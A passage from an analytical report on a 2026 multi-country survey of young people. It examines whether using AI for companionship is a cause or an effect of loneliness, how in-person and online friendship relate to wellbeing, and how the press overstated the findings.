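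The same table could also result if AI makes some users lonely. Suppose lonely people are no more likely than others to use chatbots. Without AI, about 82 of the 331 users would be lonely, the same 25 percent as among non-users. If talking to AI makes another 53 of them lonely, the total is again 135.

Or AI might reduce loneliness. If 165 of the users would be lonely without AI, and it relieves the loneliness of 30 of them, the number of lonely users is again 135.

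A survey that questions each person once would find 41 and 25 percent in all three cases. Taking AI companionship away would reduce the number of lonely people by 53 in one case and increase it by 30 in another. Anyone deciding whether to restrict these products for teenagers would need to know which case is closest to the truth, and the size of the gap between the two percentages doesn't show that.

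### Four explanations and what each predicts

Lonely people may seek out AI because it is an easy way to get company. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most kids say they use chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. This fits the explanation, but it groups three feelings together, so it doesn't show how many kids use chatbots because they are lonely.

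Some of the link between loneliness and AI companionship may come from how researchers define AI companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center counts seeking company "when they feel lonely" as one of its uses. People who never feel lonely can't do this, so a question worded this way would find more users among lonely people, regardless of how chatbots affect them. Gallup's question may or may not have had this problem.

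If this explanation is right, users were already lonelier than their peers before they first talked to a chatbot. Starting or stopping chatbot use should not change how lonely they feel, beyond normal variation.

AI use could also make people lonelier by reducing their contact with others. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Taking personal problems to AI could similarly reduce contact. *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean news article, describes a survey that asked 1,110 Gen Z jobseekers in South Korea whom they turned to first with a worry. Friends came first with 31 percent and generative AI second with 26 percent, ahead of family with 18 percent. A young woman who tells a chatbot about her failed interview may not tell her sister. Once may not matter, but if it kept happening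 for a year, they could know much less about each other.

If using AI for companionship makes young people lonelier, users and non-users should have been about equally lonely to begin with, and the users should have become lonelier afterwards. Users should also see their friends less than before, and feel less lonely some time after they stop. Loneliness among young people as a whole should rise as AI companionship spreads, whereas it should stay the same if AI merely attracts people who are already lonely. This last prediction is difficult to check because much else in young people's lives changes over the same years.

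A third factor, such as a lack of support, could drive both loneliness and AI use. Hopelab (2026), an American youth mental health organisation, and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22 about using AI for emotional support. Hopelab describes strained mental health systems and gaps in the support that young people say they need. For example, a 16-year-old who has waited five months for a therapist may feel lonely and talk to a chatbot because they lack support, without either causing the other. Interviews with 30 people can show how this happens but can't measure how common it is.

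The missing support can also be informal. The 74, an American education news site, quotes Lee, a researcher at the Rithm Project, who argues that young people feel they lack permission to be their "real, unfiltered selves" around others. One girl told her that everybody goes to prom to look cute, take a picture, eat and leave. A social life like that could leave someone lonely even around other people, and make a chatbot that always responds warmly more attractive.

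This explanation is easy to confuse with the idea that lonely people seek out AI. If a boy turns to a chatbot because a lack of support has made him lonely, loneliness is still the reason he uses it. A lack of support is a separate cause only if it also leads people to AI when they aren't lonely. For example, a boy whose parents work evenings might chat with an AI character over dinner just because the flat is quiet.

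If a third factor fully explains the link between loneliness and using AI for companionship, users and non-users with equally good support should be equally lonely. Finding the 16-year-old a therapist should reduce her loneliness and her use of the chatbot, while taking away the chatbot would leave her just as lonely.

However, a single shared cause would probably explain only part of a large gap. Digital attachment can illustrate this because its link with loneliness is known. Suppose that 40 percent of AI companionship users and 20 percent of non-users have very high attachment, and that everyone else has low attachment. If 42 percent of people with very high attachment and 20 percent of those with low attachment are lonely, as Век's figures indicate, then about 29 percent of users and 24 percent of non-users would be lonely. The gap would be less than 5 points, even though users are twice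 as likely to have very high attachment.

Finally, AI may leave people less lonely than they would otherwise be. 김 also reports on Elon University's survey of American adults, in which half of those who used chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions said the conversations made them feel better when stressed or upset. One respondent said AI helped them get through lonely moments. These are users' own impressions, and users can't know how they would have felt if they had gone for a walk or rung a friend instead.

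If lonely young people turn to AI companions and the companions help, users should start out lonelier than their peers but end up less lonely than people who started out equally lonely and didn't use AI. They should also feel worse if they lose access. AI companions would already have narrowed the loneliness gap between users and non-users in the survey, so the gap would be wider if they didn't exist.

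A chatbot can relieve a person's loneliness in the short term and worsen it over time. A student who feels better after talking to a chatbot every night might never get lonely enough to join the climbing club where she would have made friends. She would say at bedtime that the chatbot helps, but by the end of the year she might be lonelier than she would have been without it.

Each of the four explanations is probably true of some of the survey's roughly 5,000 users. The evidence that lonely people seek out AI seems the most direct, since young people give loneliness as a reason for using it, but using it could still make them more or less lonely afterwards.

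### Why adjusting for age, sex and country wouldn't remove the gap

Adjusting for age would remove any part of the gap that arose because, for example, 22-year-olds were both lonelier than 15-year-olds and more likely to use AI for company. In the invented example, though, age has nothing to do with the gap. If the same percentages apply to a group of 200 girls in Canada, all aged 17, then 60 are lonely, and 27 of those use AI for companionship, as do 39 of the other 140. As before, 41 percent of the girls who use AI this way are lonely, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The same would be true of 20-year-old men in Japan. Researchers could make this comparison for every combination of age, sex and country, average the results and still find a gap of 16 points.

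The gap remains because the girls differ in how lonely they were before they tried AI, which researchers can't tell from their age, sex and country. Researchers can't correct for this difference by adjusting for loneliness measured in the same survey, because that is the outcome they are trying to explain. They would need to know how lonely each girl was beforehand.

Adjusting for family relationships, household money and safety at home would help more, since these could plausibly affect both loneliness and AI use. The survey included questions on all three, but the answers are rough measures. A girl who argues with her father about homework and one who hasn't spoken to him in months might both say that the relationship is "not very good". If girls like the second are lonelier and talk to chatbots more, some of the gap in loneliness will remain after the adjustment and look like an effect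 of AI.

Adjusting for too many factors can also hide a real effect. Suppose AI makes people lonelier entirely by reducing the time they spend with friends. If researchers adjust for that time by comparing only users and non-users who see their friends equally often, the gap in loneliness will disappear and AI will look harmless. With only one round of answers, researchers can't tell whether someone saw little of her friends before she started using AI or only afterwards.

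### What questioning the same people again would add

Surveying the same people repeatedly would show how lonely users were before they started using AI for companionship. In the example, 165 people are lonely and don't use it. If 45 of them started over the next year, researchers could compare how their loneliness changed with how it changed for the other 120, who were also lonely at the start.

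If 60 percent of both the new AI users and the others are still lonely a year later, AI has probably made little difference. If the figure is 73 percent for the new users and 60 percent for the others, that would suggest AI does harm, while 47 percent for the new users would suggest it helps. Researchers could make the same comparison among the 504 people who were neither lonely nor using AI, to see whether those who start using it are more likely to become lonely.

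Forty-five people are too few to determine whether AI helps with loneliness, since the margin of error would be about 14 points. A sample 16 times as large, roughly the size of Gallup's, would reduce that to below 4 points if nobody dropped out. But some people always drop out, and if the loneliest users are the least likely to answer the second questionnaire, AI will look more helpful than it was.

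Timing is a harder problem, because people often try a chatbot during a bad patch, and bad patches tend to end. A first-year student who knows nobody in September might start talking to ChatGPT in October and feel much better by February because she has made friends on her course. Comparing her with an equally lonely student who didn't use AI helps only if that student's loneliness was just as temporary. A researcher who sees only the answers to two surveys could also easily blame the chatbot for loneliness that came first, for example if someone turned to AI because his best friend had moved abroad between the surveys.

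Researchers could rule out some other explanations for young people's loneliness by asking them on their phones several times a day how lonely they feel and whether they have just talked to an AI, then comparing each person's answers over time. Shyness or a difficult father doesn't change from day to day, so it can't explain why someone feels lonelier on one day than another. But young people may well talk to a chatbot on their worst evenings, so researchers would need to know how they felt before each conversation as well as after it. A few weeks of answers would still show mainly short-term relief. To find out whether young people end up with fewer friends, researchers would have to keep asking for a year or more.

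## In-person friends, online-only friends and wellbeing

Most young people who use AI for companionship probably have human friends too. In the median country, only 7 percent of respondents lacked a close friend they saw in person. If that share held across the whole sample, then even if all of them used AI for companionship, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33 percent who did.

The findings on human friendship are more detailed than those on AI, but they also leave cause and effect unclear. Young people with good in-person friends are less lonely. Their friends may make them less lonely, or less lonely people may find it easier to make good friends.

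### Three kinds of friendship

The researchers sorted friendships by how people keep in touch: in person, mostly online after meeting in person, or only online.

Close in-person friends were much more common than close online-only friends (93 versus 37 percent). Respondents also rated in-person friendships more highly, with 41 percent calling theirs high quality, compared with 26 percent for online-only friendships. If the 41 and 26 percent are shares of the people who have each kind of friend, about 38 percent of young people have a high-quality in-person friendship and about 10 percent have a high-quality online-only one. These estimates are rough because they come from multiplying medians that may be from different countries.

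Ninety-three percent of respondents have a close in-person friend, and 4 percent have only close digital friendships. That leaves about 3 percent, or roughly 480 respondents, with no close friend of any kind.

Of those with close online friends, 68 percent wanted more time with friends in real life. That figure alone doesn't show that they are disappointed with online friendship. The coverage gives no matching figure for people whose friends are all in-person, and many of them would probably like more time with friends too. Some of the 68 percent may have meant that they want to meet their online friends.

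The categories describe how friends keep in touch now, which may differ from how they met. Two boys who met in an online game and now see each other every weekend would presumably count as in-person friends. Media researchers call this a "mixed-mode" friendship, according to edit-magazin's *Like, chat, connect* (2025).

### How friendship quality relates to loneliness and life evaluation

Young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but Gault quotes the researchers as finding "no comparable difference" for online-only friendships. Young people with an excellent online-only friend were about as likely to be lonely as those with a mediocre one.

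Respondents with medium- or high-quality in-person friendships also tended to rate their lives higher, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*. Those with an online-only friend showed no comparable advantage once the researchers accounted for their other friendships.

Век adds that young people with a good in-person friendship had about twice the odds of being in the best-off group as those without one. The Russian word for odds is also the everyday word for chances, so the article could instead mean twice the probability. If 20 percent of people without such a friendship are in the best-off group, doubling their odds from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.5 would put the share among those with one at 33 percent, while doubling the probability would put it at 40 percent.

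### Whether online friendship is weaker or lonelier people have it

Online friends may help less with loneliness than in-person friends do. A friend at school can walk home with you or notice that you've stopped eating lunch. A girl who spends her evenings talking to people on Discord may still have nobody to sit with during the day, when she feels most alone.

A 2013 Canadian study of more than 5,000 people had a similar result. According to a blog post by BACA, it found that networks of online friends had "zero or negative correlations" with wellbeing. But a network of online friends in 2013 could include hundreds of people someone barely knew, so the result is weak evidence about having one close online friend.

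One reason to be careful with the Gallup result is that nearly nine in ten people with a close online-only friend also have an in-person friend. For most of them the online friend is an extra, so the quality of that friendship may not affect their wellbeing much. Online friendship could still matter a great deal to someone who has nobody else.

The survey can't test that very well. The 4 percent with close digital relationships and no in-person friend come to about 640 people, and some of them may have friends they once knew in person. Splitting them evenly into high, medium and low quality would leave a little over 200 in each group. Even in a random sample, two groups of that size would have to differ by nearly 10 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

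Online friends could also be helping people who were lonelier to begin with. Suppose that 40 percent of the young people who form a high-quality online friendship were lonely beforehand, compared with 30 percent of those whose online friendships stay mediocre. If the high-quality friendships end loneliness for a quarter of the lonely people who have them, and the mediocre ones have no effect, the survey would find 30 percent of both groups lonely even though the high-quality friendships had helped.

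Another survey result fits this explanation. Gault quotes the researchers as finding more loneliness among young people who frequently talk online with "strangers or online-only friends" than among those who frequently talk with in-person friends or family. Lonely people may go online to find someone to talk to. Since young people with online-only friends are also more likely to use AI for companionship, this could account for part of the loneliness among AI users. The result is hard to interpret, though, because it combines strangers with friends, and arguing with strangers under a video is very different from a nightly call with someone you've known for three years.

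The closest online friendships may also stop being online-only. *I'm Petting the Laptop, Which Has You Inside It* (2025), a study of online friendship, notes that these friendships evolve over time. If close online friends are more likely to arrange to meet, their friendships move into the in-person category, and the friendships that remain online-only are the weaker ones.

This alone could produce a gap in quality like the one in the survey, even if friendships that begin online are as good as any others. Imagine that 100 friendships begin online and 41 become high quality, the same percentage as for in-person friendships. If 24 of those 41 pairs meet in person, but only 12 of the other 59 do, 64 friendships remain online-only. Of those, 17 are high quality, or 27 percent, which is almost exactly what the survey found.

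The in-person result doesn't establish that better friendships reduce loneliness. Depression could cause both loneliness and poor friendships, since a boy who becomes depressed may stop answering messages and lose friends. Lonely people may also judge their friends more harshly, but this alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between in-person and online-only friendships. Lonely people would presumably rate their online-only friends harshly too, yet loneliness doesn't fall as the quality of those friendships rises.

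The coverage gives no results for friends who met in person but now talk mostly online. This group would help test whether regular face-to-face contact matters. If the quality of these friendships is linked to less loneliness, the shared history may matter more than being in the same room. If it isn't, regular face-to-face contact is probably what matters.

In-person friendship probably has some advantage, since it would be surprising if seeing friends made no difference to loneliness. The evidence that online friends don't help is much weaker.

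### Groups for whom online friends may matter more

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Younger and LGBTQ Adults in the U.S. Stand Out for Finding Friendship Online* (McClain, 2026) on the same day as the Gallup report. It found that 24 percent of US adults first met at least one of their friends online. The share was 43 percent among those aged 18 to 29 and 8 percent among those aged 65 and over. Most people who made friends online have since met them in person.

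The Digital Wellness Lab had studied online friendship too, in a survey of 1,598 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in July and August 2025. Half had friends they knew from online spaces and had never met, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *Key Insights from Our Pulse Survey*. The three surveys counted different things:

| Who answered | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 2026 | A close friend known only online | 37 percent in the median country |
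| US adults aged 18 to 29, 2026 | A friend first met online, including those since met in person | 43 percent |
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17, 2025 | A friend known from online spaces and never met in person | About 50 percent |

The Lab also reports that 57 percent of boys and 43 percent of girls had *close* online friends they had never met, which again averages about half, so the word "close" doesn't seem to explain why the Lab's figure is higher than Gallup's. American teenagers may have more online friends than young people elsewhere, or the difference may come from their age or from the questions.

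Among American teenagers with online-only friends, 67 percent considered these friendships as important as their in-person ones. Gallup found that 26 percent rated online-only friendships as high quality. These findings are compatible because a teenager can consider two friendships equally important without rating either as high quality.

Online friends may matter more to LGBTQ people, who may know few others like themselves nearby. McClain reports that 45 percent of LGBTQ adults had a friend they first met online, compared with 22 percent of other adults. Age probably explains some of this gap. If half of LGBTQ adults were under 30, 30 percent were 30 to 49, 12 percent were 50 to 64 and the rest were older, Pew's figures for each age group would imply that 33 percent had such a friend, so age would explain about half the gap. The rest could reflect a greater need for online friends, though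 these figures don't measure how much those friends help.

Boys may also get more from online friendship than girls do. In the Lab's survey, boys reported a stronger sense of belonging than girls on nearly all kinds of platforms, and the gap was largest in gaming spaces. Playing together gives them something to do besides talk, which may make it easier to keep a friendship going without meeting in person.

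The Lab found that teenagers with the least support from friends, family or school also felt the least belonging online, while those with more support from friends or school felt more. It concludes that its findings "contradict the idea" that teenagers go online to make up for a lack of connection elsewhere.

That conclusion goes too far. The Lab measured how much belonging teenagers felt online, not how hard they had looked for it. A boy with no friends at school might try to compensate by joining four Discord servers and feel out of place in all of them. Some teenagers may also feel that they don't belong anywhere, and so give low scores to every question about belonging.

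Family support followed a different pattern, with teenagers who had moderate support feeling more online belonging than those who had high or low support. This leaves open the possibility that teenagers look online for what they don't get at home.

In the same survey, 70 percent of teenagers had a sense of belonging and 56 percent reported feeling like an outsider around other people, so at least 26 percent must have reported both. Having a close friend, online or in person, doesn't necessarily stop someone from feeling left out in a group.

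Teenagers may also have fewer chances than adults to turn an online friendship into an in-person one. The Lab found that 36 percent of teenagers who made friends on social media had met those friends in person, while most of the adults in Pew's survey had. A 14-year-old usually can't travel across the country to meet someone from a game, and her parents might have good reasons to stop her. She may have more mixed-mode friendships when she is 22.

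It's also unclear whether online social life reduces the time teenagers spend with in-person friends. Hales's *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* describes a three-year study of 653 teenagers in which early social media use was not associated with less time with friends. This is better evidence than a single survey because the study followed the same teenagers over time. But social media use includes much more than online friendship, and some teenagers may have spent less time with friends even though the group showed no overall link.

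### Home, money and trusted adults

Life evaluation was more strongly linked to conditions at home than to friendship. Young people who thought their household was financially comfortable, always felt safe at home and had a good relationship with a parent or other main caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those with the opposite experience of all three. According to Век, the researchers adjusted this difference for other characteristics, including digital habits.

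The 3.4-point gap is between the most fortunate group and girls who never feel safe at home, whose families can't pay their bills and who have bad relationships with their mothers. Most respondents were presumably somewhere in between. Solving one of these problems wouldn't raise a girl's rating by 3.4 points. If the three factors contributed equally and their effects added up, each would account for just over 1.1 points.

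Mood may also explain part of the link. Respondents judged their lives, family finances and relationships in the same questionnaire, and someone who is depressed may judge all of them more harshly. The Digital Wellness Lab's belonging survey included more factual questions about money, such as whether the family owned a dishwasher and how often it had taken holidays abroad in the past year. A teenager's mood is unlikely to change the answers to these questions, but they miss debts and unpaid rent, which may affect the teenager more.

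Even allowing for mood, feeling unsafe at home very likely makes a young person's life worse. The survey can't prove this, but the direction of cause is easier to believe here than for most of the digital habits.

Young people who had a trusted adult outside the family also tended to rate their lives higher, as did those who took part in group activities in person every week. Lacking such an adult was the characteristic that most distinguished respondents with no close friends, even after adjusting for family relationships, so poor family relationships are unlikely to fully explain the link.

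A trusted adult could help someone make friends. A football coach, for example, gives a boy a reason to see the same people every week and may notice if they leave him out. But shyness could instead explain why a boy has neither a trusted adult nor a friend, if it makes him avoid both the coach and the team. The result also depends on the small group of respondents with no close friends. If there were about 480 of them, that is around 30 per country, too few to show whether the pattern is the same in Japan and Brazil.

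Young people who felt safe walking alone after dark also rated their lives higher. Safety and money may also affect friendship, since someone who can't safely walk home from a friend's flat after dark, or can't afford the bus, may message the friend instead of visiting. Some of the apparent benefit of in-person friendship may therefore come from living somewhere that makes it easy to see people. The articles don't make clear whether the researchers allowed for home circumstances when they compared loneliness across levels of friendship quality.

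### Short videos and scrolling when lonely

Scrolling through short videos was the only online activity linked to lower life evaluation after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, country and other factors, and 72 percent did it often or very often. Watching longer videos had no such link. Young people who went online to get things done, buy and sell, or make and post content rated their lives slightly higher, while communicating with others online had no noticeable link to life evaluation.

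This suggests that screen time isn't the whole problem, since an hour of long videos takes as much time as an hour of short ones. But people may choose long and short videos in different moods. Someone who watches a 40-minute documentary has probably decided to, while someone who is bored or upset may start scrolling without deciding anything.

The World Happiness Report (2026) has broadly similar findings. It links social media, gaming and browsing for fun to lower life evaluations, and communication, news, learning and content creation to higher life satisfaction. In its data from Latin America, platforms built for social connection were associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms where an algorithm chooses the content, such as short-video feeds, tended to be associated with lower happiness.

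The two reports differ on communication, which showed no noticeable link with life evaluation in Gallup's data. This may be because Gallup's result combines conversations with very different people. If talking with family and in-person friends is linked to higher life evaluations, and talking with strangers to lower ones, the two could cancel out.

Young people also scroll because they feel lonely. Six in ten said they often or always did so when lonely, according to Gault. The Child Mind Institute found that heavy passive scrolling was linked to greater loneliness, The White Hatter reports, but loneliness leading people to scroll would produce the same link, even if scrolling did no harm.

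Surprisingly, young people who scrolled to cope with loneliness found it about as helpful as those who coped by spending time with someone in person. The comparison may overstate how much scrolling helps, because people who found it useless had probably stopped using it to cope. People who found time with friends useless had probably stopped relying on that too, but giving it up takes more of a decision than putting down a phone.

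"Helpful" can also mean different things. A student might call twenty minutes of funny videos helpful because they distracted her from feeling lonely, and an hour with a friend helpful because it left her with plans for Saturday. The ratings don't show how she felt the next day or whether she was less lonely a month later. Still, scrolling is free and available at midnight, when most friends are asleep, which helps explain why so many people turn to it.

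Scrolling could also affect wellbeing by reducing sleep. Hopelab's *New Poll Finds 88% of Young People Doomscroll* (2026) reports that half lose more than an hour of sleep a night. Doomscrolling means repeatedly viewing an endless stream of negative content, so it only partly overlaps with watching short videos. Watching football clips until one in the morning isn't doomscrolling, for example, but it leaves a student just as tired at school.

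### Digital attachment

Among the reported comparisons of digital habits, wellbeing differed most by digital attachment, the researchers' combined measure of phone and online habits. Among respondents with very high attachment, 51 percent had symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression, compared with 23 percent of those with low attachment. The figures for pronounced loneliness were 42 and 20 percent.

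Both problems were therefore about twice as common among the most attached. But most of this group did not report pronounced loneliness, and nearly half did not have moderate or severe symptoms. A parent can't conclude from these figures that a daughter who is always on her phone is lonely or depressed.

The figures compare the two ends of the scale, and the press accounts don't give results for people in the middle, who may be the majority. It's therefore unclear whether loneliness rises steadily with attachment or is much higher only among the most attached. If attachment were the cause, a steady rise might suggest that cutting down a little would help almost anyone. If only the most attached were much lonelier, it would make more sense to find out what was wrong in their lives.

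Trouble at home is one possibility. A boy who doesn't feel safe around his father may spend every evening in bed with his phone, and feel lost without it because it's how he reaches his friends. He would score high on digital attachment and could easily be anxious and lonely. Taking away the phone would lower his score, but he would still be afraid of his father and find it harder to talk to anyone about it.

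## How the press reported the findings

Journalists began covering the report within a day of its publication. Some led with the finding that a third of young people turn to AI for company, while others led with family life or in-person friendship and said little or nothing about AI.

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* appeared on FingerLakes1, a news site in upstate New York. It links to the same Gallup article as Gault, SecurityLab and the second of two articles in Век.

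*Generación Z e inteligencia artificial* (Parolari, 2026) also covered the findings for Gizmodo's Spanish edition, and *Studie* (Knudsen, 2026) covered them in Norwegian for the technology site Digi.no. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) is a reader-submitted extract from Gault's article.

| Article | Date in November 2026 | What came first | Wording for the 33 percent |
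|---|---|---|---|
| Gault | 18 | In-person friends, then AI | "had an AI companion", later "used it as a companion" |
| SecurityLab | 18 | AI as a companion | "uses" AI as a companion, later "used" it for friendly conversation |
| FingerLakes1 | 19 | Money, safety at home and caregivers | Absent from the headline and main findings |
| Век | 20 | Family life and safety at home | Absent from the headline and main findings |
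| Knudsen | 23 | AI friendship | "have" an AI companion |
| Parolari | 23 | AI as a friend | "uses" AI as a friend, later "had ever" turned to it |
| Век | 29 | In-person friendship | No mention of AI |

Gault, SecurityLab, FingerLakes1 and both Век articles give the age range and the number of countries. They also include the researchers' warning that the survey doesn't show cause, which press coverage of surveys often omits. Their problems are mostly in the headlines and verbs.

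### From "used" to "rely on"

Having used AI for companionship, having an AI companion and relying on one are different things.

A 20-year-old has used AI for company if she couldn't sleep before an exam in March and spent an hour telling Gemini how nervous she was. But if a journalist asked her in November about her AI companion, she might not know what he meant.

Everyone who has an AI companion has used AI for companionship, but some people have used it that way without having a companion. The share who have one therefore can't be higher than the share who have used AI for companionship, and could be much lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 330 out of 1,000 young people have tried it, 110 still talk to the same chatbot every week, and 30 would find it hard to stop. Then 33 percent have used AI for companionship, 11 percent have an AI companion and 3 percent rely on one. A headline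 saying that 33 percent "have" an AI companion would overstate the share by a factor of three, and one saying that 33 percent "rely on" one would overstate it by a factor of eleven.

Parolari defines the real figure, 33 percent, most clearly: it is the median across the 16 countries of the share of young people who had "alguna vez" (ever) turned to AI in this way. If he is right, a single conversation years ago was enough to count, and the share among all 15,925 respondents could be somewhat above or below 33 percent. His headline, that one in three young people already use AI "como amigo" (as a friend), is less precise because it suggests regular use.

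Parolari is also the only one of these journalists to give the share of respondents using AI for companionship in individual countries, 37 percent in both Argentina and Spain. Argentina brings the number of countries named in the press to 12. He probably chose these two because many of his readers live there, so their shares may not be the highest of the 16 countries. Both are close to the median. Each country had about 995 respondents, which gives a margin of error of around 3 points.

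The strongest wording comes from an article in the American technology magazine WIRED, published on or before 23 November. Knudsen credits and links to the article, and its web address contains the words "over a third of Gen Z rely on AI for friendship". The published headline may differ, because web addresses often preserve a working headline.

Almost every part of that phrase goes beyond the survey result. Thirty-three percent is slightly less than a third, although the figures for Argentina and Spain are more than a third. Gen Z includes people in their late twenties, whom the researchers didn't survey. "Friendship" is a stronger word than "companionship", and "rely on" implies dependence when a respondent may have had only one conversation.

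Knudsen's article uses "have", which is better than the "rely on" in WIRED's web address. His headline, however, is about how common it has *become* to have a "KI-kompis" (roughly, an AI mate), and a photo caption describes AI friendship as more and more mainstream. That may well be true, but the survey can't show it because it asked each person only once and there is no earlier figure to compare.

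Slashdot dropped the word "Massive" from the headline of Gault's article but reproduced his opening, including the phrase "had an AI companion" and the slightly inflated count of more than 16,000 respondents. The extract left out the more careful phrase "used it as a companion," which appears several paragraphs down in Gault's original.

In the passages Gault quotes, the researchers themselves use the word "companion", writing about what makes "an AI companion" meaningful and how young people rate "their AI companionship". A reporter on a deadline could easily go from that wording to reporting that a third of young people have an AI companion. The researchers could have made that less likely by putting the exact question next to the percentage.

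Some surveys do ask about having an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reported that more than a third of the young people surveyed in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, said they had one. The story appeared two months before Gallup's report. Because the percentages were similar, a reader who saw both could reasonably think that Gallup's survey had confirmed Young Life's, but the two surveys asked different questions.

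Smaller changes in wording also altered other results:

- Gault writes that 93 percent had at least one "strong" in-person friendship. The researchers asked about close friends, and only 41 percent rated such a friendship as high quality.
- SecurityLab reports that 12 percent of Polish users gave their AI companionship a "positive" rating. The 12 percent gave it a *high* rating, and someone who chose "medium" may have been perfectly content.
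- Век gives 26 percent as the share of high ratings among people who have "only an online friend". Read literally, that describes the 4 percent with no in-person friend, but the figure covers everyone who rated an online-only friendship.

### Careful about AI, less careful about friendship

SecurityLab has the most alarming headline, which translates as "The algorithm will listen, but it won't save you", and follows it by asking what is wrong with the generation that chose to talk to a language model. Two-thirds of the young people surveyed had never used AI for company, and nearly all had a close friend they saw in person, but the word "chose" suggests that they picked chatbots over each other.

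The article is much better than that headline, and less alarming. It explains that the survey can't show whether chatbots increase loneliness or lonely people seek them out. It is also the only account here that cites an experiment, from the University of British Columbia, and it adds that specialists have found no convincing evidence that friendship with AI in itself destroys real social ties.

Parolari refers to a worrying sign in the headline and writes in the summary beneath it that researchers are warning about the link with loneliness. In the passage Gault quotes, the researchers warn instead that their findings can't explain the link. The first warning would give a parent reason to take away her son's chatbot, while the second is a reason to find out why he is lonely.

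The same journalists were less careful about human friendship, where cause is at least as hard to establish. Gault writes that stronger friendships "made people happier no matter how the connection was made", but the survey can't show that friendship made anyone happier. His claim that this held however people connected is also hard to reconcile with a result he reports later, that loneliness did not differ with the quality of online-only friendships.

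He also writes that scrolling "works to dispel loneliness" almost as well as seeing a friend, but the researchers measured only how helpful people thought it was. He concludes that material conditions shape friendships more than access to a chatbot does. But his evidence is about having a trusted adult outside the family, which isn't a material condition, and he quotes no comparison of its effect with a chatbot's.

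Век also implies causation in its headings. Its headline of 29 November says scientists have found out which friendship "makes young people happier", although the article describes only statistical links. The earlier article has a section on what else "helps" young people feel better, which covers group activities and trusted adults. But that article explains the 3.4-point gap in life evaluation well, warning that improving one of the three home circumstances wouldn't automatically raise anyone's rating by that much.

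Perhaps these claims went unchecked because they are easy to believe. Most people think that friends make them happy, so a sentence that assumes this doesn't seem to need checking. The claim that chatbots cause loneliness more obviously needs checking, and the researchers had supplied a quotable warning about it.

### What the researchers told journalists

The researchers' comments in Gault's article come from the written report, not from interviews. SecurityLab and Век's second article paraphrase the report and quote nobody.

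The coverage left unanswered some questions that a short phone call might have settled, such as whether one conversation was enough to count as companionship and how much lonelier the users were. An outside survey researcher might have pointed out that people who join online panels may use chatbots more than their peers.

FingerLakes1 comes closest to providing this missing information. Its article says that 14 of the samples were nonprobability samples and names the Pinterest Impact Fund as a supporter. It also describes nearly every result as an association and says that the anxiety and depression figures come from a screening questionnaire. SecurityLab and Век's second article mention neither the nonprobability samples nor the Pinterest Impact Fund.

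FingerLakes1 is therefore the most accurate of these accounts on the survey as a whole. Its emphasis is close to that of Gallup's own landing page, which puts friendship first and mentions "emerging AI companionship" much later in the sentence. But FingerLakes1 is little use to readers who want to know about AI. Gault's article is the best for them, despite its opening, because he quotes the researchers at length and includes the ratings from Australia and Poland. Parolari is more exact about the 33 percent figure, though.

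In the median country, 33 percent of people aged 15 to 22 had at some point used AI for company. None of the press reports put the result quite this plainly, though it would fit in the first line of a news story.

### The study in the argument over school phones

The FingerLakes1 article also connects the survey to a policy debate. New York's phone-free schools law requires school districts, charter schools and BOCES (regional bodies that run programmes for several districts) to restrict unsanctioned use of smartphones and other internet-enabled devices. The restriction lasts the whole school day, including lunch and study halls, with exceptions that include emergencies, health needs and approved lessons.

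The site's staff use the study fairly. They present the findings as broadening the debate beyond screen time and note that the results aren't estimates for New York. But readers could take "beyond phones" in the headline to mean that the researchers found phone rules irrelevant.

The researchers did not test the effect of school phone restrictions, and nothing in the coverage suggests that they compared students at schools with and without them. New York schools were open for only about the first four of the survey's twelve weeks, and many respondents were old enough to have left school. The measure of digital attachment also includes phone use in bed at night, which school rules don't cover.

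Home circumstances had stronger links with life evaluation than phones did, so opponents of the law might argue that the state should focus on those instead. But phones may deserve more attention because a school can quickly remove them from classrooms, while it can't make a student's father less frightening or pay the family's rent.

Supporters of school phone restrictions can't claim much from the survey either. Scrolling short videos was associated with lower life evaluations, but a girl who can't scroll at lunch may scroll for longer after dinner. Schools also restrict phones to reduce distraction in lessons, and asking students to rate their lives is a poor test of whether the restrictions help them follow lessons.

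Researchers could learn more by questioning students before and after their school introduces a ban, and at the same times questioning students at similar schools without one. If only the students at the school with the ban began to see more of their friends, that would be reasonable evidence that the ban had helped.

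## How other surveys compare

In the United States alone, survey estimates of the share of teenagers who use AI for companionship, or something close to it, range from 12 to 72 percent. Gallup's 33 percent falls within that range but isn't a sensible average of the results, because the researchers asked different people different questions.

### Five surveys and what they counted

The survey most like Gallup's came from its partner, the Digital Wellness Lab. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds in Brazil, France and the United States who had used an AI chatbot. About 30 percent of the Americans, 34 percent of the Brazilians and 13 percent of the French often used chatbots to socialise.

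Young Life's *about the study* (2026) describes a survey of 7,105 people aged 13 to 24 in 11 countries. According to Christian Today's *Third of young people now turning to AI for friendship, research finds*, 35 percent reported using an AI companion. Some results in the article are dated 2025, so the fieldwork probably took place that year, although Young Life published in September 2026.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center screened 4,031 American adults who use the internet. It classed 27 percent as AI companion users, meaning they had used a chatbot for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes in the previous six months.

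Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed American teenagers and found that 72 percent had used AI companions, according to slides by Robb, the study's author.

A 2026 survey of US adults aged 18 to 28, by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, reportedly found that 23 percent had used AI as a friend. That figure is secondhand and comes without a sample size or the exact question, so it deserves less weight than the others.

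| Survey | People surveyed | Fieldwork | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
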